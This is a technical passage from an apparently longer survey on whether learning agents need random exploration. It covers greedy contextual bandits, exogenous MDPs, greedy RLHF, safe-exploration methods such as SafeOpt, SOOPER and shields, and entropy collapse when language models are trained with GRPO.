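A designer may not know whether the contexts are diverse enough, so Bastani and colleagues added a safeguard called Greedy-First. The agent starts out greedy. After $t_0$ rounds, it begins to sum $XX^\top$ over the patients who received each arm and check the smallest eigenvalue of each sum. If any of these eigenvalues is below $\lambda_0 t/4$ after $t$ rounds, the agent permanently switches to an algorithm that explores. In the example with one score, each treatment would need at least 50 patients among the first 400. The second algorithm can be an upper-confidence-bound rule, so Greedy-First doesn't need random exploration even after it switches.

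Greedy-First has logarithmic regret even without covariate diversity, under weaker assumptions that are common for such problems. With two arms and diverse contexts, it will probably never switch to exploring. If some arm is never the best choice, Greedy-First always switches eventually, because an agent with low regret has to stop using that arm and so collects too little data on it to pass the test.

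The researchers simulated 1,000 problems in each of four settings, with two arms and 10,000 rounds. In the two settings with diverse contexts, greedy choice had the lowest regret and Greedy-First never switched. In the other two, which added a constant term, the greedy agent still succeeded in many runs, but it failed often enough for its average regret to grow linearly. Greedy-First did best there, although it switched in only 69 runs in one setting and 139 in the other.

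Results on four healthcare datasets were mixed. The greedy agent and Greedy-First did best on two of them, while on a third the greedy agent got stuck. The fourth concerned doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The greedy agent had the lowest regret there, even though it never gave any patient the high dose and so never learned which patients needed it. Those patients were so few that learning about the high dose added more regret than it saved before the data ran out. Bastani and colleagues note that the greedy agent would have done poorly if mistakes with those patients had counted for more.

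Greedy choice still often works well in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bietti and others that compared contextual bandit algorithms on 524 public datasets. On more than 400 of these datasets, the greedy agent had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms.

### Small variations in the options

Even small random variations can be enough for a greedy agent to learn if all the actions share the same unknown weights. In the earlier example of a web page with a headline and a picture, the greedy agent kept showing the page $(+1,-1)$ because its false weights of $0.2$ and $-0.2$ predict a reward of 0.4 there, the same as the true weights of 0.6 and 0.2. Now suppose the picture's code varies slightly by chance from visitor to visitor. When it is $-0.9$, the average reward is 0.42, but the agent predicts 0.38. After enough such visits, the agent revises its weights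 without ever choosing a page for which it predicted a lower reward.

Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, analysed this effect by adding Gaussian variation of size $\rho$ to the features of every action. Their greedy agent updates its estimates once every $Y$ rounds, where $Y$ has to be at least of order $1/\rho^2$, up to logarithmic factors. They measure Bayesian regret, which averages over a prior distribution for the unknown weights. If some other algorithm has regret $R_0(T)$ after $T$ rounds of a given problem, then the version of the greedy agent that knows the prior satisfies

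$$\text{greedy regret} \;\leq\; Y\,R_0(T/Y) + \text{a negligible term}.$$

If the other algorithm's regret is $\sqrt{T}$, for example, the bound for the greedy agent is about $\sqrt{YT}$, which is ten times as large when $Y = 100$. Halving the variation would multiply the required $Y$ by four and double the bound. The bound holds whether the other algorithm explores at random or by a deterministic rule, so exploration of any kind can reduce regret only by a factor that grows logarithmically with time.

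The proof shows that the greedy agent's data could replace the other algorithm's. Suppose the other algorithm would have tried an action whose features are halfway between those of two actions the greedy agent took. The average of the two observed rewards has the correct mean for that action but only half the usual noise variance. Adding the missing noise gives a number with the same distribution as a real trial. Since the features vary in every direction, $Y$ rounds of greedy data are very likely enough to simulate one trial of any action the other algorithm might take. After $t$ rounds, the greedy agent therefore has at least as much information as the other algorithm would have after $t/Y$ rounds. The agent never has to run this simulation, which is only a step in the proof.

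Unlike covariate diversity, this condition allows one action to be best in every round. What the agent learns from that action also applies to the others, because they share the same weights. But Raghavan and colleagues proved that even when all actions vary together, there are still problems where every algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

### When only demand is unknown

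A shop that orders stock each morning may know its prices, its costs, and how orders and sales change its stock, but not how many customers will come. If its orders don't affect demand, the shop can work out afterwards what any other ordering policy would have earned.

Suppose the shop earns 6 for each item sold and pays 1 for each item left overnight. It raises its stock to two items every morning, and over three days customers ask for 3, 1 and 4 items. The same three numbers give the result of every alternative:

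| Stock each morning | Items sold | Items left overnight | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 29 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 0 | 40 |
| 4 | 3, 1, 4 | 1, 3, 0 | 44 |
| 5 | 3, 1, 4 | 2, 4, 1 | 41 |

Although the shop has never stocked more than two items, it can see that stocking four would have been best. Three days are too few to establish which policy is best, but each further day adds information about all the policies.

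Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, study the general form of this problem. In an exogenous MDP, the state has two parts. One part, such as the stock level $x$, depends on the agent's actions. The other, such as demand $\xi$, changes by itself. The next stock level is a known function, for example

$$x_{h+1} = \max(x_h + a_h - \xi_{h+1},\, 0),$$

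where $a_h$ is the order, and the agent also knows the reward function. It has to learn only the probabilities with which one level of demand follows another.

The simplest of their greedy algorithms counts how often each level of demand has followed each other level, treats the resulting frequencies as the true probabilities, and computes the best policy for that model. This is certainty equivalence, but it doesn't get stuck here, because the agent collects the same data about demand whatever it orders. With $H$ steps per episode and $|\Xi|$ possible levels of demand, Liang and colleagues proved that the regret after $K$ episodes is at most of order

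$$H^2\,|\Xi|\,\sqrt{K},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't depend on the number of stock levels or possible orders, so a shop that can order up to 1,000 items has the same guarantee as one that can order up to ten. They also extended the result to continuous stock levels, using a linear approximation of the values. If that approximation cannot represent the true values exactly, the bound includes an additional loss in every episode.

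In their experiments, greedy learning did better than optimistic exploration. One test used small artificial problems with five values for each part of the state, three actions and 250 episodes. Another simulated a storage operator that bought and sold as prices changed. In such problems, an optimistic agent gives up some reward to learn things it would have observed anyway.

These guarantees depend on observing the outside process itself. If a shop has two items in stock and three customers each want one, it records only two sales. Unless it also counts the customers it turns away, it may keep stocking too little because it never sees the extra demand. The guarantees also don't apply to a storage operator so large that its trades change the price.

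In all these cases, greedy choice succeeds only because the agent can learn from its data the value of actions it did not take. The shop can calculate those values from demand because it knows how orders affect profit. If large orders earned a discount that the shop didn't know about, it could not learn this from the demand record, and a shop that underrated large orders might never place one. Liang and colleagues proved more generally that every purely greedy algorithm of the kind they studied has linear regret on some small MDP with unknown dynamics or unknown rewards.

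The theorem shows that each greedy algorithm fails on at least one problem without the structure of an exogenous MDP, not that it fails on all of them. Their conclusion that this structure is necessary for greedy learning to work is therefore too strong as a statement about individual problems. The patients in the contextual bandit also have unknown rewards, but the diversity of the contexts provides the missing information.

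### "Greedy" learning from human preferences

Recent work on language models seems to give further support to learning without exploration, but it uses the word "greedy" differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to give responses that people prefer. A common assumption is that each response $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $R(x,a)$, and that people prefer the first of two responses with probability

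$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,a_1)-R(x,a_2))}}.$$

The training objective usually also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the model before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model's probabilities $\pi_0$, multiplied by $1/\eta$. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(a|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a|x)\,e^{\eta R(x,a)}.$$

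*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that estimates $R$ from the comparisons so far and puts the estimate straight into this formula. The paper calls the algorithm greedy because it adds no optimism bonus. The algorithm still draws its responses at random from the resulting probabilities, and it compares each one with a response drawn from the reference model.

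If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps each response's probability from falling below $e^{-\eta}$ times its probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives one response 90% of the time and another 10%. Even if the learner wrongly estimates their rewards as 1 and 0, with $\eta = 1$ it gives the second response about 4% of the time, so it keeps getting data that can correct the mistake.

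Wu and colleagues proved that the regret grows logarithmically with the number of comparisons, the same order as for earlier optimistic algorithms. This regret includes the penalty, so it compares the learner with a policy that is itself random. The bound also has a factor of $e^\eta$, which is 2.7 at $\eta = 1$ but 148 at $\eta = 5$. As $\eta$ grows, the penalty weakens, the policy comes closer to always choosing the response that looks best, and the guarantee weakens. In simulations with six possible responses and $\eta = 1$, the greedy learner did about as well as the optimistic ones, with slightly higher regret in longer runs.

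A greedy agent also needs a source of coverage under other penalties. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, showed that regret grows similarly slowly for a broad class of penalties, assuming that the features of the available responses provide enough coverage. Their main bound for greedy sampling is inversely proportional to a measure of that coverage.

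Kang (2026) states in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that "greedy" does not mean choosing responses deterministically here. The learner collects data by drawing both responses in each comparison at random, but the paper measures the reward a developer would lose by always giving the response that the learned reward function ranks highest. Kang proved that the total of this loss stays bounded however long learning continues, so a deterministic target policy can become correct while the behaviour policy remains random.

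The proof assumes that the learner's set of candidate reward functions contains the true one, and that each candidate gives one response a higher reward than all the others by at least a fixed margin. The second assumption is hard to satisfy for a language model, because it can often express the same answer in several equally good ways. In Kang's simulation, again with six responses, the loss per round fell almost to zero well before round 100. The true rewards had the required margin, but one candidate function gave all responses the same reward, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't meet all its conditions.

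These results on preference learning show that a learner may not need an optimism bonus when the training objective already keeps its choices random, so none of them supports deterministic action during learning.

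## Is learning safer without random actions?

Regret measures a bad action as lost reward, which later rewards can outweigh. But some actions, such as the parcel robot driving down a stairwell, can do damage that no later reward can repair, even if they happen only once. The safety argument against stochastic actions is that an agent that keeps acting at random will sooner or later take such an action.

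### How small risks add up

Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent has ten actions in every state, and one of them is catastrophic. Its estimates are already good enough that it never takes that action by greedy choice. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a random pick still lands on the catastrophic action on $0.05/10 = 0.5\%$ of steps. The probability that the agent takes it at least once in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-0.005)^n,$$

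which is 39% after 100 steps and over 99% after 1,000.

A designer would have to cut $\varepsilon$ to about 0.0005 to bring the risk over 1,000 steps down to 5%. The agent would then try each harmless alternative only about once in 20,000 steps, because uniform picks cannot favour the harmless ones. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ over time doesn't solve the problem either. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, the risk is 53% over the first 1,000 steps and 76% over the first million. It approaches certainty as the run continues, because a schedule that makes the agent retry every good action for ever also makes it take the catastrophic one eventually.

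However, a deterministic rule can be less safe. UCB1 tries every arm once before comparing them, so with ten arms it is certain to take the catastrophic one within ten steps. The epsilon-greedy agent has only a 5% chance of doing so in that time. If the designer knows which action is catastrophic, the agent can draw at random from the other nine without risk. Safety depends mostly on how much the agent knows about an action before trying it.

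### Noise that wears out a robot

Random actions can also damage a physical machine gradually. If the parcel robot receives 60 speed commands a second and each includes fresh noise of 0.1 metres per second, successive commands typically differ by about 0.14 metres per second. To follow them exactly, the motor would need to produce an acceleration of about 8.5 metres per second squared, close to that of free fall, in constantly changing directions. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2021) describe the jerky motion that such noise causes on real robots and warn that it can lead to poor exploration or even damage.

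Their remedy keeps the randomness but changes it less often. The noise is a function of the robot's state. The agent draws the function's coefficients at random and keeps them for a number of steps, so the same state always gets the same action until the next draw. Raffin and his co-authors trained three real robots this way, including a four-legged one and a remote-controlled car. The red noise that López and Cruz tested in simulation also made movements much smoother. So a designer can avoid much of this wear without giving up random exploration.

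### Certifying an action before trying it

A safer approach is to test only actions that the agent can show to be safe from what it already knows. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this for problems where an agent has to find the best setting of a system, such as a controller's gain. Every setting has an unknown score, and a setting is unsafe if its score is below a threshold $h$. The method works as follows:

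1. The designer supplies at least one setting that is known to be safe, and a limit $L$ on how fast the score can change between settings.
2. The agent fits a Gaussian process to its measurements. This is a statistical model that predicts the score of every setting together with its uncertainty, which gives a lower bound $l(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)$.
3. The agent certifies a new setting $x'$ if some setting $x$ that it has already certified satisfies $l(x) - L\,|x-x'| \geq h$. The score at $x'$ is then above the threshold even in the worst case.
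4. Among the certified settings, the agent considers those that might be the best and those that might help it certify more. It tests the one with the largest gap between $u(x)$ and $l(x)$.

Suppose the parcel robot can drive at 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second, and its score at speed $v$ is $10-4(v-1.5)^2$, as before. The robot doesn't know this formula, but it knows that the score changes by at most 8 for each metre per second. The parcel may fall off if the score is below 7, which rules out speeds above 2.37. The robot starts at 1 metre per second and measures a score of 9, give or take 0.5. The true score is therefore at least 8.5, and it can't fall below 7 unless the speed changes by more than $1.5/8 \approx 0.19$ metres per second, so the robot certifies speeds up to 1.19 as safe. It then repeatedly tests the highest certified speed, which extends the limit to 1.45, 1.76 and 2.04. The certified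 range now includes the best speed, 1.5, and the robot has never tested an unsafe one.

SafeOpt chooses each test without a random draw, but its safety comes from testing only settings it has certified as safe. If the agent picked at random from those settings, every test would be just as safe, though the agent would probably need more of them. The same guarantee holds for any rule that explores only within the certified settings, called the safe set.

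The guarantee depends on the designer's inputs being correct. If the true limit on the rate of change is 20 instead of 8, the robot may certify an unsafe speed. The robot also cannot cross a range of unsafe speeds to reach safe ones. If speeds between 1.6 and 1.8 made the trolley shake dangerously, the robot might never find out that 2 is safe. The approach has worked on real robots, but *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) points out that it typically ignores how actions affect later states and handles only a few parameters.

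### A random policy with a cautious fallback

 Wendl and colleagues extend safe exploration to full reinforcement learning with a method called SOOPER. The agent has to keep the expected total cost of each episode, such as the damage from collisions, within a budget $d$. Both the policy it is learning and the conservative policy it falls back on choose their actions at random. At each step, the agent does the following:

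1. It draws an action $a_t$ from the policy it is learning.
2. It estimates the total cost of the episode if it takes $a_t$ and then follows the conservative policy.
3. If the estimate is below $d$, it takes $a_t$. Otherwise it draws an action from the conservative policy instead.

The test in the third step is

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau) \;+\; \gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t) \;<\; d,$$

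where the sum is the discounted cost so far and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever the agent's model of the environment is uncertain. Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has already used 6, and its model predicts a further cost of 2. If the penalty is 1 on a familiar floor, the total is 9 and the robot takes the action it drew. If the penalty is 3 on an unfamiliar floor, the total is 11 and the conservative policy takes over.

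After each episode, the agent updates its model and trains its next policy on simulated episodes. When the test fails, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the conservative policy would still earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid the fallback when it can safely earn more without it. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which makes it optimistic about reward, but it stays pessimistic about cost.

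Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget in every episode. Their bound on regret over $N$ episodes grows like $\sqrt{N}$ times a factor that depends on how much there is to learn about the environment. The proof assumes that the dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, with known limits, and that the model's uncertainty intervals contain the truth. The conservative policy must also meet the budget under every model the agent initially considers possible. Since the agent applies the test after drawing an action, the random draw doesn't weaken the guarantee.

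But the guarantee limits only the expected cost, which is too weak for an accident that must never happen. If the budget were an average of 0.01 collisions per delivery, a policy that caused one collision in every hundred deliveries would satisfy it.

In simulation, the researchers changed the dynamics after training the conservative policy and before learning began. SOOPER stayed within its budget on all five tasks, and its final reward was at least as high as that of every competing method that also did so. In a further test, a remote-controlled race car receiving 60 commands a second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The conservative policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward and kept to the safety limit throughout. In these experiments, the researchers estimated uncertainty from the disagreement between neural networks, which may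 not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

### Checking that recovery is still possible

A stricter goal is to limit the probability that the system ever leaves a set of safe states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a shield for this, which checks each action and replaces it if necessary. The designer supplies a simple backup controller and a smaller set of states in which this controller can keep the system indefinitely. Before each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took its proposed action and the backup controller then took over for a fixed number of steps. It allows the action only if all the likely states are safe and the system ends up back in the smaller set.

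The risk still adds up over steps here, but the designer can choose how large it is at each step. If the shield allows a risk of 0.0001 per step, the total over 1,000 steps is at most 10%. The epsilon-greedy agent at the start of this section had a risk of 0.005 per step, 50 times as high. The 10% limit holds only if the shield's Gaussian-process model gives reliable uncertainty estimates.

The shielded agent trains its policy with an algorithm that relies on random actions, but this training happens inside the learned model, where a crash does no harm. The table compares the shielded agent with two methods that limit only the expected cost: constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a version of PPO that penalises cost. Each entry gives the average return and the probability of staying safe at the end of training.

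| Task | Shielded agent | CPO | PPO with cost penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving at a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Mountain car with a wall to avoid | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Reach a target behind an obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The comparison favours the shield in one respect, since the other two methods had no backup controller. Staying safe greatly reduced the shielded agent's reward on the first task. Goodall and Belardinelli also report temporary safety violations early in training, before the model was well calibrated.

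On the hopping robot, the shield replaced the agent's action at every step with one from the backup controller. The robot earned the full bonus for staying upright, but the learned policy never controlled it because the set of states the backup controller could handle was too small. A shield can thus make any policy safe, random or deterministic, but what the agent can learn to do safely depends on the backup controller.

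### Planning for more than the best guess

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested more directly what makes learning safe. Their method, SBSRL, uses a deterministic policy in its theoretical version. The agent draws $M$ possible models of the environment at random and adjusts them to stay consistent with its data. It then chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest predicted reward, subject to two conditions:

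$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \leq d-\Delta \;\;\text{for every sampled model } f^m, \qquad J_s(\pi) \geq d_\sigma.$$

$J_c$ is the expected cost, $d$ is the budget and $\Delta$ is a safety margin. $J_s$ measures how uncertain the agent is about the states and actions it expects to encounter, so the second condition requires a minimum amount of exploration. If the greedy policy meets this condition, the agent follows that policy. If no safe policy meets it, the agent stops exploring.

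The researchers compared SBSRL with a version that applied the cost limit only to the average model, the agent's best guess. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode, while the best-guess version exceeded it on both. They then tested a neural-network version of SBSRL on a race car like the one in the SOOPER experiment, with three repetitions. It improved on its starting policy and remained safe, while the best-guess version incurred higher costs. The two versions differed in how they handled uncertainty, not in whether they acted at random, so removing chance from the actions would not have made the best-guess version safe.

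Vignola and colleagues proved that SBSRL keeps the expected cost within the budget with high probability, provided that at least one sampled model is close to the truth. The number of samples needed to ensure this can be enormous. It is about

$$M \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{e^{-k d_x}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure, $d_x$ is the number of quantities that describe the state, and $k$ depends on how accurate the initial model is and how close a match is required. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $k = 3.5$, the agent needs about 3,300 samples for two quantities and 3.6 million for four. In practice, far fewer were enough in the experiments.

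### How determinism can add to the danger

An optimistic agent such as R-MAX rates untried actions highest. If the parcel robot is such an agent and has never entered the stairwell, it will head straight for it. An agent that explores through occasional random steps might take much longer to get there.

SafeOpt and SOOPER avoid this by letting the agent explore only where its pessimistic estimates indicate that it is safe. With this restriction, optimism about reward is not always enough to find the best policy. The agent may also have to test an unpromising action at the edge of the safe set, because the result could show that better actions beyond it are safe. SafeOpt's fourth step and the minimum exploration in SBSRL allow for such tests.

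A deterministic policy also repeats its mistakes. Suppose 100 robots share estimates that wrongly rank a wet ramp as the best route. If they act deterministically, all 100 keep taking the ramp until new data change the estimates. If each robot instead chooses the ramp with probability 0.6, about 40 take another route on the first trip. Randomness can therefore limit the damage from a wrong estimate, although it causes damage when the estimates are right.

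On the other hand, a repeatable mistake is easier to find before deployment. A tester needs to check a deterministic policy's action in a given state only once. If a random policy takes a dangerous action with probability 0.1% in that state, 1,000 tests have a 37% chance of missing it, though the tester could find it by inspecting the probabilities directly if they are available.

### When a safe policy loses its noise

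Many designers train a noisy policy and deploy it without the noise. A policy that meets a safety limit during training may exceed it in use. Suppose the robot's trolley rattles most at 1.5 metres per second. The penalty is 1 at that speed and falls by 0.5 for every 0.1 metres per second above or below it, until it reaches zero. A policy that aims for 1.5 with noise of 0.1 has an average penalty of about 0.61, which satisfies a limit of 0.7. Without the noise, the robot always drives at 1.5 metres per second, and the penalty of 1 exceeds the limit.

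Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a bound on this change. If the expected cost changes at a limited rate, then

$$\bigl|J_{\text{noisy}}(\theta)-J_{\text{det}}(\theta)\bigr| \;\leq\; L\,\sigma\sqrt{d}.$$

Here $L$ measures how sharply the cost can change, while $\sigma$ and $d$ are again the size and dimension of the noise. In the example, $L = 5$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $d = 1$, so removing the noise can change the cost by at most 0.5, and the actual change is 0.39. To be certain of meeting a limit of 0.7 after removing the noise, the designer could train the policy to meet a limit of 0.2, or use less noise.

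The paper's algorithm, C-PG, gives each safety limit a penalty weight. It alternates between changing the policy to reduce the task's loss plus the weighted violations, and raising the weight of any limit that the policy exceeds. Montenegro and colleagues proved that the final policy comes close to the best deterministic policy that meets the limits, if the noise is small enough and the problem has no poor local optimum. But the policy may exceed the limits during training, so C-PG doesn't solve the problem that SOOPER and the shield address.

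D-PGPD, a method from 2025, learns a deterministic policy under a safety limit without adding noise. It relies on randomness in the environment to provide enough variation. It is guaranteed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with an amount of data of order $\varepsilon^{-18}$, so halving the error could take about 262,000 times as much data. This is an upper bound, and the method may need much less data in practice, but no comparable guarantee yet shows that noise-free learning under constraints needs little data.

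### An agent that has to try everything

All these guarantees rely on prior knowledge, such as a safe starting point or a limit on how fast the dynamics can change. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied what happens to an agent that cannot rule out any environment a computer could simulate. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment $\nu$,

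$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{with probability 1}.$$

$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the value of the agent's policy after the history $h_{<t}$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve from there. The agent therefore only has to do as well as possible from its current position. A broken robot at the bottom of the stairwell counts as optimal, because every action there is worth nothing. This requirement is much weaker than low regret, which also counts the loss from the fall.

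The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions leads to almost maximal reward for ever. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is certain to be either destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is incapacitated if it eventually stops having recurring opportunities to cause its own destruction with more than negligible probability.

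The proof first shows that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must repeat every possible plan infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the robot keeps passing the stairwell but drives into it only a finite number of times, say three. There is a computable environment that is identical to the real one until the robot drives in a fourth time, and then gives maximal reward for ever. Since the robot never drives in a fourth time, its experience and behaviour are the same in both environments. In the second environment it keeps passing up the maximal reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal there.

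If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least $p$, its chance of surviving $k$ attempts is at most $(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.001$, this is less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000 attempts. The chance of survival goes to zero as the attempts continue, so the agent can escape destruction only if the opportunities for them stop.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents whose average loss goes to zero. Their result covers both Thompson sampling, which chooses a model at random, and BayesExp, which explores whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold. Replacing random exploration with deliberate exploration doesn't help an agent that has to consider every possibility.

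The word "incapacitated" may overstate the harm in some cases. If a gate blocked the stairwell, the robot could no longer destroy itself there but could still deliver parcels. However, the theorem covers every means of destruction, and a real-world agent with access to none of them would have lost many ordinary abilities.

A more important limit of the theorem is that it requires the agent to be optimal in every computable environment. SafeOpt assumes a bound on how fast the score can change, which rules out a very high score hidden just beyond a dangerous setting, so it never has to look for one. The theorem shows that to remain both safe and capable, an agent must make some assumption of this kind or give up the guarantee of optimality.

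A Bayes-optimal agent may give up that guarantee on its own. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that it never switches to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start and returning to the first if it fails has a value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to about 99%. Trying again then has a value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring and may miss a large reward, though it also stops taking risks to find it.

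### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. At each step, a mentor, such as a human expert, chooses the action with probability $\beta$. Otherwise Mentee takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward according to its current beliefs:

$$\pi^M = \beta\,\pi^{\text{mentor}} + (1-\beta)\,\pi^*.$$

The probability $\beta$ is higher when Mentee expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's policy by watching the mentor. The random draw decides only whether Mentee or the mentor acts, so it never makes Mentee try an arbitrary action.

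Since Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it can gain only a finite amount of information. Cohen and his co-authors use this to prove that $\beta$ goes to zero, so the mentor has to step in less and less often. They also prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. It may do better, because it can combine what it has learned into a plan the mentor never followed.

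In an experiment, Mentee moved around a grid of 100 squares, where some squares gave rewards and others were traps with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The mentor chose Mentee's action on about 7% of steps.

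Mentee explores more safely but loses the guarantee of finding the best policy. If the mentor never takes the lift, Mentee may never learn that the lift is better than the corridor. Mentee also needs enough time from a mentor who can be trusted to avoid disasters. Even then, only the exploration is safe, because Mentee may misjudge an unfamiliar situation and destroy itself by taking the action it believes is best.

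## Do language models need random sampling to improve by reinforcement learning?

A language model can fail at a mathematics problem thousands of times without damaging anything, so safety is a weak reason to avoid random actions during this kind of training. Developers usually train reasoning models by sampling their words at random and rewarding correct answers. With the standard method, the model learns nothing if its answers are identical, but there are other ways to vary them besides random sampling.

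### Eight answers to one question

Each token the model writes is an action. The state is the question plus everything written so far, and each new token is added to the end. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an environment contains no chance, so all the randomness is in the model's own choices. A greedy language model therefore lacks the variety that TD-Gammon got from its dice. The reward normally comes only at the end, for example 1 if a checking program accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise.

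In GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, often eight. Each answer gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. Training then makes the tokens of answers with positive scores more likely, and those of answers with negative scores less likely. If one answer in eight is right, it scores about 2.65 and each of the others scores −0.38.

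Under greedy decoding, all eight answers are the same. They get the same reward, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing, whether the answer was right or wrong. (In practice a small constant in the denominator prevents a division by zero.)

Random sampling helps only if the sampled answers receive different rewards. If the model has a 0.5 probability of answering correctly, a group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones 99% of the time. If the probability is 0.01, the group contains a right answer only about 7.7% of the time, since $1-0.99^8 \approx 0.077$. The model would need to sample about 230 answers for a 90% chance of getting at least one right.

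An answer with probability zero never appears, so training cannot reinforce it directly. Softmax gives every token some positive probability, but developers often exclude the unlikely ones when sampling. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write code by sampling only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Training on other questions may still make an excluded answer possible later, because the model uses the same parameters for every question.

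The zero scores come from comparing identical answers, not from determinism alone. A trainer could give every wrong greedy answer a fixed penalty, and repeated penalties might eventually make another answer the most likely one, but they would barely indicate which alternative to prefer. Evolution strategies get useful comparisons by changing the parameters between greedy answers. ReMax, according to Yang and colleagues, compares one sampled answer with the greedy one, so only one of the two needs to be random.

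### Training uses up the randomness

Another problem with sampling is that GRPO tends to make the model less random as it learns. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training. In runs of 2,400 updates, 73% of the fall in policy entropy and 76% of the improvement came in the first 200 updates. By update 800, a third of the way through, the figures were 94% and 93%.

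Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve fitted the results of each model:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is accuracy on test questions, $H$ is the average entropy per token, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the model and its training data. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$, for example, accuracy would be 33% at an entropy of 1, 44% at 0.5 and 50% at 0. The model cannot go beyond 50%, because its entropy cannot fall below zero. Cui and colleagues concluded that such a model exchanges entropy for performance and stops improving when the entropy runs out.

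Entropy falls because the answers that earn rewards are mostly ones the model already favours. For a small update, the change in entropy is roughly proportional to

$$-\,\text{Cov}\bigl(\log \pi(y|x),\, A(x,y)\bigr),$$

where $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ and $A$ is its score. Suppose the model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and another with 0.3, for an entropy of 0.61. If the first answer is right and its probability rises to 0.8, the entropy falls to 0.50. If the second is right and its probability rises to 0.4, the entropy increases to 0.67. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so the first case was the usual one.

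The losses compound because, as *ENVS* (2026) notes, each update uses answers drawn from a policy that the previous update has already narrowed. According to *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), low entropy also limits the size of the policy gradient, much as the softmax gradient vanishes in a bandit when one arm's probability approaches 1.

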